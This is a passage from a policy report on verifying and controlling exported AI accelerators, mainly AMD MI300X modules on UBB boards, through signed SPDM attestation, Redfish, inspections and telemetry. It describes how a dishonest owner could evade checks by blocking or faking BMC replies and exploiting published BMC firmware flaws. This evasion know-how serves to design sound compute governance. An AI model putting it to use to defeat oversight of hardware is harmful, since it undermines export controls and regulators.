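| Location, by timing signed replies | The module's key and the speed of light | Block the reply, or delay it so that the chip seems farther away |
| Usage licence inside the module | The module's firmware, counter and storage | Withhold a new licence, which stops the chip |
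| Serial number through PLDM or Redfish | Every controller on the route | Substitute another number |
| Power, temperature and error readings | The sensor and every controller on the route | Invent or replay them |
| "Verified" status in Redfish | The controller that reports it | Report success without a check |
| Presence and slot number | Wiring on the baseboard | Report a module that is not there |
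| Power cap, reset or shutdown | The controller and the control wires | Ignore the order, or report that it worked |

Signed replies can pass through an untrusted baseboard management controller (BMC) because the BMC cannot change them without invalidating the signature. This holds even if the BMC has a security flaw or the owner wrote its firmware. A regulator could even accept signed replies relayed by an ordinary program on the host.

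The strongest checks are the ones that existing modules are least certain to support. OCP's draft recommends attestation but does not require it, AMD and Intel have not publicly shown that each module can sign a report, and the usage licence is still a proposal. Most boards today do provide the unsigned readings.

A valid signature proves that a chip with a particular key replied, but not that the building contains no other chips. An owner could keep its licensed modules online and answering while running smuggled ones in the next room. A registry would not expose the smuggled chips if they had never been in it, or if their records listed another company as the owner.

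Outside measurements can sometimes expose false readings. The training run in the earlier example, 10^25 operations in a month, needed about 370 MI300X boards. At 6 kilowatts per board, the modules alone would draw 2.2 megawatts, so if the owner reported them as idle, the site's electricity use would be too high to match. A single board's draw would be too small to notice in a large data centre's total.

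### Published flaws in the controllers

Manufacturers and official bodies regularly publish flaws that would help an owner take control of a management controller. AMD's February 2025 bulletin covered three in the MI300X's baseboard controller. According to Supermicro, a privileged user could crash the controller's services or delete its files. The bulletin does not describe a way to falsify readings, but an owner could use a crash to interrupt a check and then blame the interruption on a fault. Dell's *DSA-2025-085* lists 01.24.10.11.76 as the corrected firmware for Dell's version of the board.

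Server BMCs have had more serious problems. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software, to its list of flaws that attackers are actively using. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the security firm that disclosed it. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and notes that attackers can use it without logging in. US federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

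A flaw in Cisco's server controller also let strangers bypass the login. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Cisco Products* (2026) warns that an attacker could change any user's password, including an administrator's. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026) adds that the attacker could then change hardware settings and switch servers off and on.

In January 2026, Supermicro announced two flaws in how its BMCs check firmware signatures. An attacker with high privileges could use them to install a specially made firmware image. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of either flaw. One affected board, the H13DSG-OM, is the main board of Supermicro's MI300X server. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, had listed a similar flaw in another Supermicro board four months before the announcement, in *CVE-2025-6198* (2025). Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro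 BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) describes a further flaw that lets an authorised user run their own code on the BMC.

| Controller | Disclosed | Severity | Access needed first | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's SMC on the MI300X | February 2025 | One high, two medium | Privileged account | Firmware bundle 24.12 |
| AMI MegaRAC | March 2025 | 10.0 | None | Vendor's instructions |
| Supermicro BMCs, including the MI300X server's | January 2026 | 7.2 | Highly privileged account | BMC firmware 01.06.10 for the MI300X server |
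| Cisco Integrated Management Controller | April 2026 | 9.8 | None | New version for each server series |
| Supermicro BMCs | July 2026 | 8.8 | Authorised account | BMC firmware update |

The severity scores are a poor guide for governance because they are based on an attacker who isn't the owner. An owner who knows the password gains little by bypassing the login. Supermicro's signature flaws have the lowest score in the table, but they are probably the most useful to a dishonest owner, who has the privileges needed to exploit them and could then run any firmware on the BMC. The MegaRAC and Cisco flaws matter more when the owner is honest and an outsider tries to shut down chips or falsify the owner's records.

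Firmware fixes have the same problem, because an owner who wants to exploit the flaw can leave the old version in place. A regulator could require the fixed version, but would need signed measurements from the BMC itself to know that the owner had installed it.

More flaws are likely to appear. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, reports that in August HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed BMC vulnerabilities across eight vendors, most of them without patches. An internet-wide scan found roughly 51,000 devices answering IPMI requests, and nearly half returned a password hash that an attacker could try to crack. Some of the vulnerable machines contained a million dollars' worth of GPUs.

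The affected software includes OpenBMC. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), written for runZero, announced critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code. AMD's baseboard controller runs OpenBMC services, but whether it includes the faulty code is not publicly known.

runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises owners to keep BMCs off the public internet and restrict access to trusted addresses. This is good advice, and a regulator that demanded a direct connection to every BMC would be asking owners to ignore it. Signed replies avoid the conflict, because the owner can pass the regulator's random numbers and the modules' answers through a relay, with no outside connection to the BMC.

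#### Flaws inside the accelerator

Signed evidence is safer, but it depends on code inside the chip that may have flaws. AMD (2026) lists a flaw in the security processor of its MI210 and MI250 accelerators that could let a local attacker read or change protected memory, and possibly run code there. AMD released the fix with version 7.0 of ROCm, its accelerator software, in September 2025. AMD does not say whether the flaw exposes any key used for attestation. If it does, an owner could copy the key before updating, and the update would not invalidate the copy.

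A much less serious flaw in the same bulletin, with a severity score of 1.8, affects the remote management firmware of four products, including the MI300X and MI325X. AMD says the flaw cannot expose GPU data, and it plans no fix because the faulty code is locked at the factory. OCP's draft also forbids changes to a module's start-up code, so if someone found a serious flaw there, it could never be fixed in any chip of that model, and a regulator might have to stop accepting those chips' signatures.

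### When a chip stops answering

An owner can defeat any remote check by blocking it, but honest owners' chips also stop responding when they fail or lose power or their network connection. A missing response is therefore a reason to ask questions, and its value as evidence depends on how often chips stop responding for innocent reasons.

If a company owns 10,000 modules and they fail at the 0.45% yearly rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 45 would fail in a year, and random variation would usually keep the number between 32 and 58. A report of 100 failures would stand out, but a company could probably sell ten modules to a smuggler and report them as broken without standing out. The 0.45% rate comes from one small group of Nvidia GPUs, so the normal range for another maker's modules could be quite different.

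A regulator could narrow this loophole by asking to see the failed modules. A failed module may be unable to sign anything, so the inspector would have to rely on its markings or have the maker examine it. Makers' warranty records would also help, because an honest owner has a financial reason to return a failed module.

The regulator could first respond to silence by asking the owner for an explanation within a few days. If the owner missed the deadline, the regulator could demand the module or send an inspector, and then refuse further export licences. Refusing licences works well against a cloud company that plans to buy next year's chips, but hardly affects a front company set up for a single purchase. Investigators would mainly learn from that buyer's silence that the chip has gone.

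Remote shutdown is a weak response when a server stops reporting, because the shutdown order would travel through the same controllers that the owner has already blocked. An expiring licence inside the module would still work, because the module stops unless a new licence arrives. It is the only penalty here that blocking makes worse for the owner, but it could also cut off honest owners.

### Seals and inspections

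OCP's draft does not require a module to have a tamper-evident seal or enclosure, which would show if someone had opened it. A regulator could put numbered seals over the screws that hold each module and over the slot for a removable controller card. An inspector could then see whether anyone had moved a module or reached the sideband wires underneath it.

The seals would be cheap, but somebody would have to check them, and ordinary maintenance would break them. Even replacing a heatsink would break a seal, because the sealed screws also hold the heatsink. The owner would have to record every repair, and the inspector would have to decide which records to believe. Seals also don't protect against altered BMC firmware, which an owner can install over the network.

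A stronger design would erase the module's keys when someone opened its enclosure. This is closer to the tamper-proof enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose. The design would need new hardware, and an accidental trigger could destroy the identity of an expensive and otherwise working chip.

Inspections can find things that remote checks cannot, including dummy servers and unregistered chips. They do not have to cover every module. If an owner has diverted a fraction *d* of its registered modules and the inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of picking at least one missing module is:

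1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If a company has diverted 1% of its modules, an inspector who checks a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it has diverted 5%, a sample of 59 is enough. The inspector has to draw the sample from the exporter's records, because a dishonest owner would leave the missing modules off its own list.

Under Avellar and Grunewald's method, owners send randomly chosen chips to an inspector. If 300 modules were away for three days each, the owner would lose 900 module-days, or 7,200 if each module came from a different eight-module server that had to stop while it was away. For a company with 10,000 modules, even 7,200 module-days is only 0.2% of a year's capacity. The inspectors' time may be the greater constraint, because BIS has so few resources.

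### Signed telemetry

A module with a suitable key could sign its power readings as well as its firmware measurements. Each report would need a sequence number and a hash of the previous report, so that the owner could not delete incriminating reports undetected. The module would also have to keep the latest number across restarts, or the owner could restart it to begin a new series.

The sideband could easily carry these reports. An hour of power readings, taken once per second and stored as two bytes each, comes to 7,200 bytes. SMBus could transfer them in about 65 milliseconds at 1 MHz, and a P-384 signature would add less than 1 millisecond. Most of the effort would go into writing and testing the firmware, which each maker would have to do for its own chips.

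Signing would stop a controller from changing a reading, but would not ensure that the sensor's reading was correct. If the sensor is a separate part on the module's circuit board, an owner could tamper with it and the module would sign the false value. That is much more work than altering BMC firmware. The owner in the training example would have to modify nearly 3,000 modules, and an inspector might notice the changes. A sensor inside the accelerator would be harder to reach. The maker would also have to report measured power rather than an estimate, because signing an estimate does not make it more accurate.

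Owners might also object to signed telemetry because it would show a regulator when a company was training models. Rahman and Tajdari could usually recognise training from readings taken once per second. A signed daily total would reveal less about the company's business, but would be much less useful for telling training from inference.

### Checks for owners who cooperate

Many useful checks don't need to withstand an attack. An exporter can read each module's serial number and public key before shipment and give both to the regulator. Customs officers can then compare the serial numbers in a crate with the export licence, though they would have to rely on labels unless they put a few modules on a test board. The extra cost is small, and the record makes later cryptographic checks possible.

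Cloud companies also have their own reasons to track where their modules are and whether the firmware is up to date. Unsigned Redfish data is good enough to find a module that a technician put in the wrong server or forgot to update. An auditor could review the same data in a yearly compliance check. Most of the cost is software and staff time, since the controllers already collect the data.

A company could give the auditor false data, but if the law made a false declaration an offence, its managers would be taking a personal risk and every engineer who helped would be a possible witness. Inspectors could also use voluntary checks to decide where to look first. If 95 of 100 owners supplied complete records, the inspectors could spend most of their time on the other five and visit a few of the 95 at random.

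## What would one check for all vendors need, and which machines would it reach?

Suppose all a regulator wanted from every licensed accelerator was a signed quarterly report identifying the chip and its firmware. The report would not include the chip's location or operation count, and nobody could use it to turn the chip off. The owner would pass the regulator's random numbers to its modules, collect the signed replies and send them back in one batch.

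The data would be easy to handle. The Open Compute Project's common format for signed evidence limits each token to 64 kilobytes. A token of that size would take less than a second to cross a 1 MHz SMBus and about seven seconds on a 100 kHz bus, which is fine because nobody is timing the reply. A company with 10,000 modules would send at most 640 megabytes a quarter.

Getting every maker to produce the same report is harder. In the table, "settled" means a specification already contains a definite rule, "permitted" means a maker may do what is needed but doesn't have to, and "omitted" means there is no rule.

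| What a common profile must fix | What exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest SPDM version | 1.2 in Palmer's document; other OCP text differs | Settled, with a conflict |
| Signature algorithm | P-384 in OCP's token format | Settled for tokens |
| Permanent chip identity in the report | Optional field | Permitted |
| Trusted certificate authorities | A separate root for each maker | Omitted |
| Published firmware hashes | A common file format, but no duty to publish | Permitted |
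| Redfish route to each module | A standard entry that the UBB profile leaves out | Permitted |
| Update duties | A method, but no deadlines | Omitted |
| Conformance test | General tools, but no attestation in the UBB profile | Permitted |

### Versions and algorithms

The draft by Blocker and colleagues asks for SPDM 1.1 or higher in its text but 1.2.1 or later in a summary table. Palmer requires at least 1.2, and OpenPRoT uses the same baseline, which would be a natural minimum for new products. But the reference measurements that NVIDIA publishes are for devices that use SPDM 1.1, so a strict minimum of 1.2 would reject evidence those devices can already provide. A regulator could accept 1.1 from machines already in service, as long as the device signs its measurements, and require 1.2 from chips sold after a certain date.

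OCP members are revising Palmer's document. In January 2026, *Addressing Note on Attestation of System Components*, by an AMD engineer (fdamato, 2026), proposed replacing a long list of recommended algorithms with a short list that every device must support. One contributor had argued that the verifier should be mainly responsible for supporting different algorithms, because it has more computing power and usually lower security requirements. This would suit a regulator, because its server is easier to update than a chip.

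Countries may not agree on which signature algorithms to use. A commenter on the same proposal was concerned that some devices or "geos" (regions) might be unable to implement ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of one quantum-resistant signature. The edition of SPDM that ISO/IEC published in February 2026 includes rules for SM2, a Chinese national signature algorithm. A Chinese maker could follow that international standard and sign with SM2 but not meet OCP's token profile, which requires P-384. This might not matter to an American export regulator, but a treaty would probably have to accept both algorithms.

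A profile that required quantum-resistant signatures immediately could exclude AMD's MI350X, unless AMD could add them through firmware. According to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*, SPDM first supported these signatures in version 1.4, from May 2025. AMD launched the MI350X a month later, so it had almost certainly finished designing the chip before that version came out.

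The revision might also change when a device measures its firmware. Palmer's version 1.1 requires new measurements for each request, but the proposal's reviewers want to let devices return saved ones. The regulator's random number would still prove that the signature was new. The regulator could also require the token's optional boot count, to learn whether a module had restarted since its last report. The count would not show which firmware the module ran between reports, and Palmer warns that some devices reboot in certain power states, which inflates the count.

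### Certificates and approved firmware

Palmer's document does not list which makers' root certificates to trust. A regulator would have to collect them from AMD, Intel and every other maker, and two states in a treaty might disagree about whose to accept.

The report also has to identify the chip permanently, which OCP's token format allows but does not require. A token must contain the certificate for the device's attestation key, but the rest of the certificate chain and a device identifier are optional. Palmer lets the owner replace the attestation key, so a registry that recorded only this key could lose track of the chip. The common profile would need to require the full chain, including the certificate for the maker's identity key. Palmer also lets owners substitute their own certificate chain, so the profile would have to ban this or require the chip to keep both chains.

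Palmer leaves several policy questions to whoever uses the document, including who may request attestation, what to do about certificates that expired while a device sat in a warehouse, and whether to admit devices that cannot attest at all. A cloud company can decide these for itself, but a regulator needs one set of answers for everybody. The regulator could accept a chip with an expired certificate if the chip's key matched the exporter's record. The question about devices that cannot attest matters more, because AMD and Intel have not shown publicly that each of their modules can. The regulator could ban modules that cannot attest, which would be severe for owners who bought them legally, or inspect a sample instead.

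Vendors are closer to a common format for approved firmware hashes. AMD and Nvidia already use the same file format, CoRIM, for some products. Xilinx describes a signed CoRIM file for AMD's MA35D card, and Nvidia supplies CoRIM data for management controllers, processor firmware and switches. OCP designed its token to match this format so a verifier can compare the token directly with a CoRIM file. The token can also contain a link to the maker's reference values.

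No OCP rule appears to require makers to publish hashes for their accelerators, or to do so before releasing the firmware. A profile could require both. It would also need to allow for updates in progress. Nvidia provides one set of values for a pair of switches because they should run the same firmware, but notes that the switches may briefly differ while one is updating. Eight modules on a board could differ for the same reason, so whoever runs the check should repeat the request before treating a mismatch as a violation.

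A hash does not show what the firmware does, so the token also has an optional field that can point to an independent assessment, such as one from OCP SAFE, a programme in which outside reviewers examine device firmware. A regulator might accept the maker's list for a report that covers only identity and firmware version, but it would have more reason to demand a review if it later added a location check or a usage limit.

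### A Redfish route to each module

Sathappan and colleagues list 24 kinds of entry for the shared UBB profile. The list includes certificates but not ComponentIntegrity, the Redfish entry through which software requests signed measurements. A board could therefore pass the profile's test without offering any way to request signed measurements from a module.

OCP members were working on this in 2026. In *GPU Accelerator Mgmt Interfaces Spec v1.1*, Leung posted for review a new draft of the specification by Blocker and colleagues. The draft defines a Redfish command that returns SPDM measurements, optionally as the raw data from the device. A regulator would want the raw data, because a controller's summary would not carry the chip's signature.

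One reviewer pointed out that the command's web address is invalid. The address also refers to the UBB as a whole, but the draft requires each module to have its own Redfish entry, so a common profile would have to state that the command works for each entry. The profile could use the standard Redfish command SPDMGetSignedMeasurements, which Nvidia already documents for its switches, instead of a special OCP version. The same reviewer was reluctant to standardise on non-standard commands.

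The new draft also makes the sideband less certain. Blocker and colleagues expected a UBB to offer both Redfish and MCTP, but in the new draft it "must" offer Redfish and "may" also support MCTP for attestation and frequent readings. A reviewer wanted to drop the recommendation for both until somebody had data showing that MCTP performs better. Losing MCTP would not weaken the signatures in a quarterly report, but it would remove an alternative route if the baseboard controller's web server failed.

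### Update duties and tests

The standards cover how to install firmware but not how soon owners must install updates or how long makers must keep issuing fixes. AMD gives the MI350X platform a three-year limited warranty, and a data centre might well use the board for longer. If someone found a flaw in its attestation code in the fifth year, the regulator would have to get a fix from AMD or stop accepting the signatures. A profile could require makers to issue security fixes for a fixed period, such as seven years, and owners to install them within 90 days. The next quarterly report would then show which modules had missed the deadline.

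Palmer requires makers to publish a statement explaining how their device meets the requirements and which options it uses. This would help a regulator compare products, but makers write these statements themselves. OCP requires more from suppliers who seek its certification marks for a product. They must run the Redfish Interop Validator with the right profile and submit the output, according to the Open Compute Project's *Manageability Profile Workstream*.

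Accelerators do not yet have an approved profile for that test. The workstream's page, which records meetings up to June 2026, lists GPU management as a draft at version 0.9.1, the same number as in July 2024. Sathappan and colleagues link to a file numbered 1.0.0, but it is in a subfolder where OCP keeps drafts. OCP approves a profile by approving its usage guide, and the GPU guide is still at the planning stage. The profile for Ethernet network cards has completed the process, so the process alone doesn't explain the delay.

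A separate tool, the Open Compute Project's *Compliance Tool for Accelerator Management* (2023), runs acceptance tests through a server's management controller and produces a score. It needs the controller's address, user name and password, so the owner would have to run it or give an inspector access. In 2024 its developers planned to add a PLDM test that uses deliberately faulty update packages. DMTF is developing its own open-source tester for MCTP and PLDM and maintains libspdm, a reference implementation of SPDM that many companies use. A test for the quarterly report could reuse much of this code.

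The test itself should include attempts to cheat. A laboratory would take one board and check that:

- each of the eight modules signs with a different key
- a module's reply to an old random number fails
- a debug build or an earlier firmware version produces a different result
- a module moved to another board keeps its identity
- the reply still verifies after passing through another maker's server BMC

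A maker could pass all of these tests with a prototype and then ship boards with different settings, so the laboratory should also buy some of its samples through ordinary dealers.

### Why a shared connector does not give shared behaviour

The OAM connector supplies a module with the right voltages and connects its management wires to the board. It does not ensure that two chips can process the same request, and AMD and Intel seem to use different protocols between the controller and the module. The connector also has no effect on whether the maker put a secret key in the chip.

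Makers could agree on a common check at the module, in the Redfish interface, or partly at each.

| | Agreement at the module | Agreement in Redfish |
|---|---|---|
| What makers must change | The module's firmware, and possibly the chip | The baseboard controller's or server BMC's firmware |
| Modules without their own keys | Cannot take part | Can appear in the inventory, but without proof |
| Testing a module away from its server | Possible with a suitable board | Needs the matching controller |
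| Products outside OAM | Only if they support the same messages | Any product with the same Redfish entries |
| Main weakness | Many chips may need a redesign | A controller could report success without checking |

For the quarterly report, the chip has to produce a signature in a format every verifier understands, and the server has to offer a standard address for requesting it. The messages between the controller and the chip can stay proprietary, because the signature will show whether the reply arrived intact. AMD could keep its own protocol for reading temperatures, and even send the signed report over it, without affecting the regulator's software.

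This division would also reduce the work for makers. They have spent years discussing how to describe sensors and which Redfish properties to require, and the report needs almost none of that. They would be more likely to agree on a profile limited to one signed token and one command than on the full management profile.

### How many accelerators use OAM

AMD and Intel do not report how many modules they ship, so revenue is used here as a rough substitute. AMD told investors that its data-centre AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $115 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. AMD's share of the two companies' total was therefore about 4%. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia's figure includes network equipment and AMD's includes the MI300A, which does not go on a UBB.

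Intel's share is much smaller. In 2024 it listed a kit of eight Gaudi 3 modules and a baseboard at $125,000, and the Gaudi 2 equivalent at $65,000. It said it would miss its $500 million Gaudi sales target for the year. Even if every sale had been the cheaper kit at list price, $500 million would have bought fewer than 62,000 modules.

Epoch AI estimates, as cited earlier, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If 2% to 5% of them are OAMs, there are very roughly 400,000 to 1 million modules on 50,000 to 125,000 boards. Chinese OAM products could push the number higher, and AMD's sales have changed since 2024, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude and can't replace a count from the makers.

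Probably at least nine-tenths of AI computing is therefore outside OAM. Most of it runs on Nvidia's chips, and Google and Amazon also use accelerators of their own design. A check that covered only OAMs would leave a smuggler many other chips to buy. It would still be worth having if Nvidia's chips faced a similar check, because buyers could otherwise avoid Nvidia's check by switching to AMD. A Redfish command and token format that also worked on Nvidia's HGX boards would reach many times more accelerators than a rule written for OAM.

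### The working group after r2.0

On 19 August 2024, the Open Accelerator Infrastructure (OAI) group, which wrote the OAM and UBB standards, received a message about a "noticeable decrease in activity". The Open Compute Project published the message with the group's files. According to the message, the original task was complete because r2.0 had given makers the base specifications they needed, and the next task would be harder for several reasons.

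New accelerator systems needed more power and more chips than a UBB could support. Designers were starting to treat the whole rack as one machine, and large customers wanted different ways of connecting the chips inside it. Makers were also raising the power limits of PCIe cards, so those cards could replace OAM for GPUs below 1,000 watts. OAM was therefore losing ground to rack-scale systems at the high end and to PCIe cards at the low end.

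The message calls the trend towards customised designs "antithetical" to what the OCP community wants. It warns that a new specification would struggle without the largest buyers, who were driving the trend. It proposes a survey, a technical workshop, a set of use cases, a new roadmap and a faster way of working together. No new OAM or UBB specification seems to have followed.

It is unclear whether the group is still active. A November 2025 copy of its Open Compute Project (OCP) page still named two leaders and mentioned weekly calls for organisations that had signed an agreement. The old web address for the OAM work now leads to OCP's general Server page, which describes twelve sub-projects and workstreams but not OAI. *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (2026), an OCP announcement from April, lists new contributions that include design principles for data-centre facilities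 and a paper on direct-current power. The group looks dormant, though OCP does not seem to have announced its closure, and private calls could continue without a public record.

Makers can keep building to r2.0 whether or not the group meets, but OAM's recommendation on attestation is unlikely to become a requirement in a later version. A regulator that wanted to make it one would do better to propose the change to OCP's hardware-management and security projects, whose members were still revising their documents in 2026.

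### Racks in place of boards

AMD's recent plans include both eight-GPU boards and rack-scale systems. The MI350X still comes as eight OAMs on a UBB 2.0 board. In January 2026 AMD announced the MI440X, an eight-GPU product for companies that want to use their existing data centres. Its largest planned system is Helios, a rack with 72 MI400-series GPUs, which AMD announced in June 2025 for release in 2026. AMD's contract to supply OpenAI with up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs begins with this rack-scale generation. Eight-GPU boards may therefore remain on sale for years while most new AMD computing power goes into racks.

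Intel has not announced a successor to Gaudi 3 on a UBB. In January 2025 it dropped plans to sell its next accelerator, Falcon Shores, and said it would concentrate on Jaguar Shores, a rack-scale system. Later that year it announced Crescent Island, a GPU for running AI models in air-cooled servers.

Chinese makers are also building larger systems. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950, which connects 8,192 of its Ascend chips and was due in late 2026. A bigger version was due in 2027. Baidu has announced systems of 256 and 512 chips for 2026. Neither company's announcement shows which module or management protocol the chips use, so a regulator could not assume a Chinese rack would respond to an SPDM request.

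The DMTF protocols do not depend on the eight-module UBB, and OCP already applies them to PCIe cards. The *SPDM* page in Nvidia's manual for its NVLink switches describes SPDM as a way to check that components are authentic. These switches link GPUs in Nvidia's rack-scale systems, so the protocol is already in use beyond the UBB. OCP has also released a Redfish profile for rack management.

The move to racks would still change how a regulator collects the reports. A rack may have a controller in every tray and another for the whole rack, and the request might pass through both. A Helios rack would need 72 signed replies, compared with eight for a UBB. The regulator would also have to track which chips belonged to which rack, because staff can replace individual trays. A registry based on each chip's key would handle these replacements better than one based on slot numbers.

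A rule that named OAM or UBB would miss these machines. If the rule covered any accelerator above a certain performance, and required an SPDM signature and a standard Redfish command, makers could meet it on a module, a PCIe card or a rack tray. The regulator would need to publish the rule well before the chips it covered were made, because a maker can add a Redfish command in a firmware update but may not be able to add a secret key after the chip leaves the factory.
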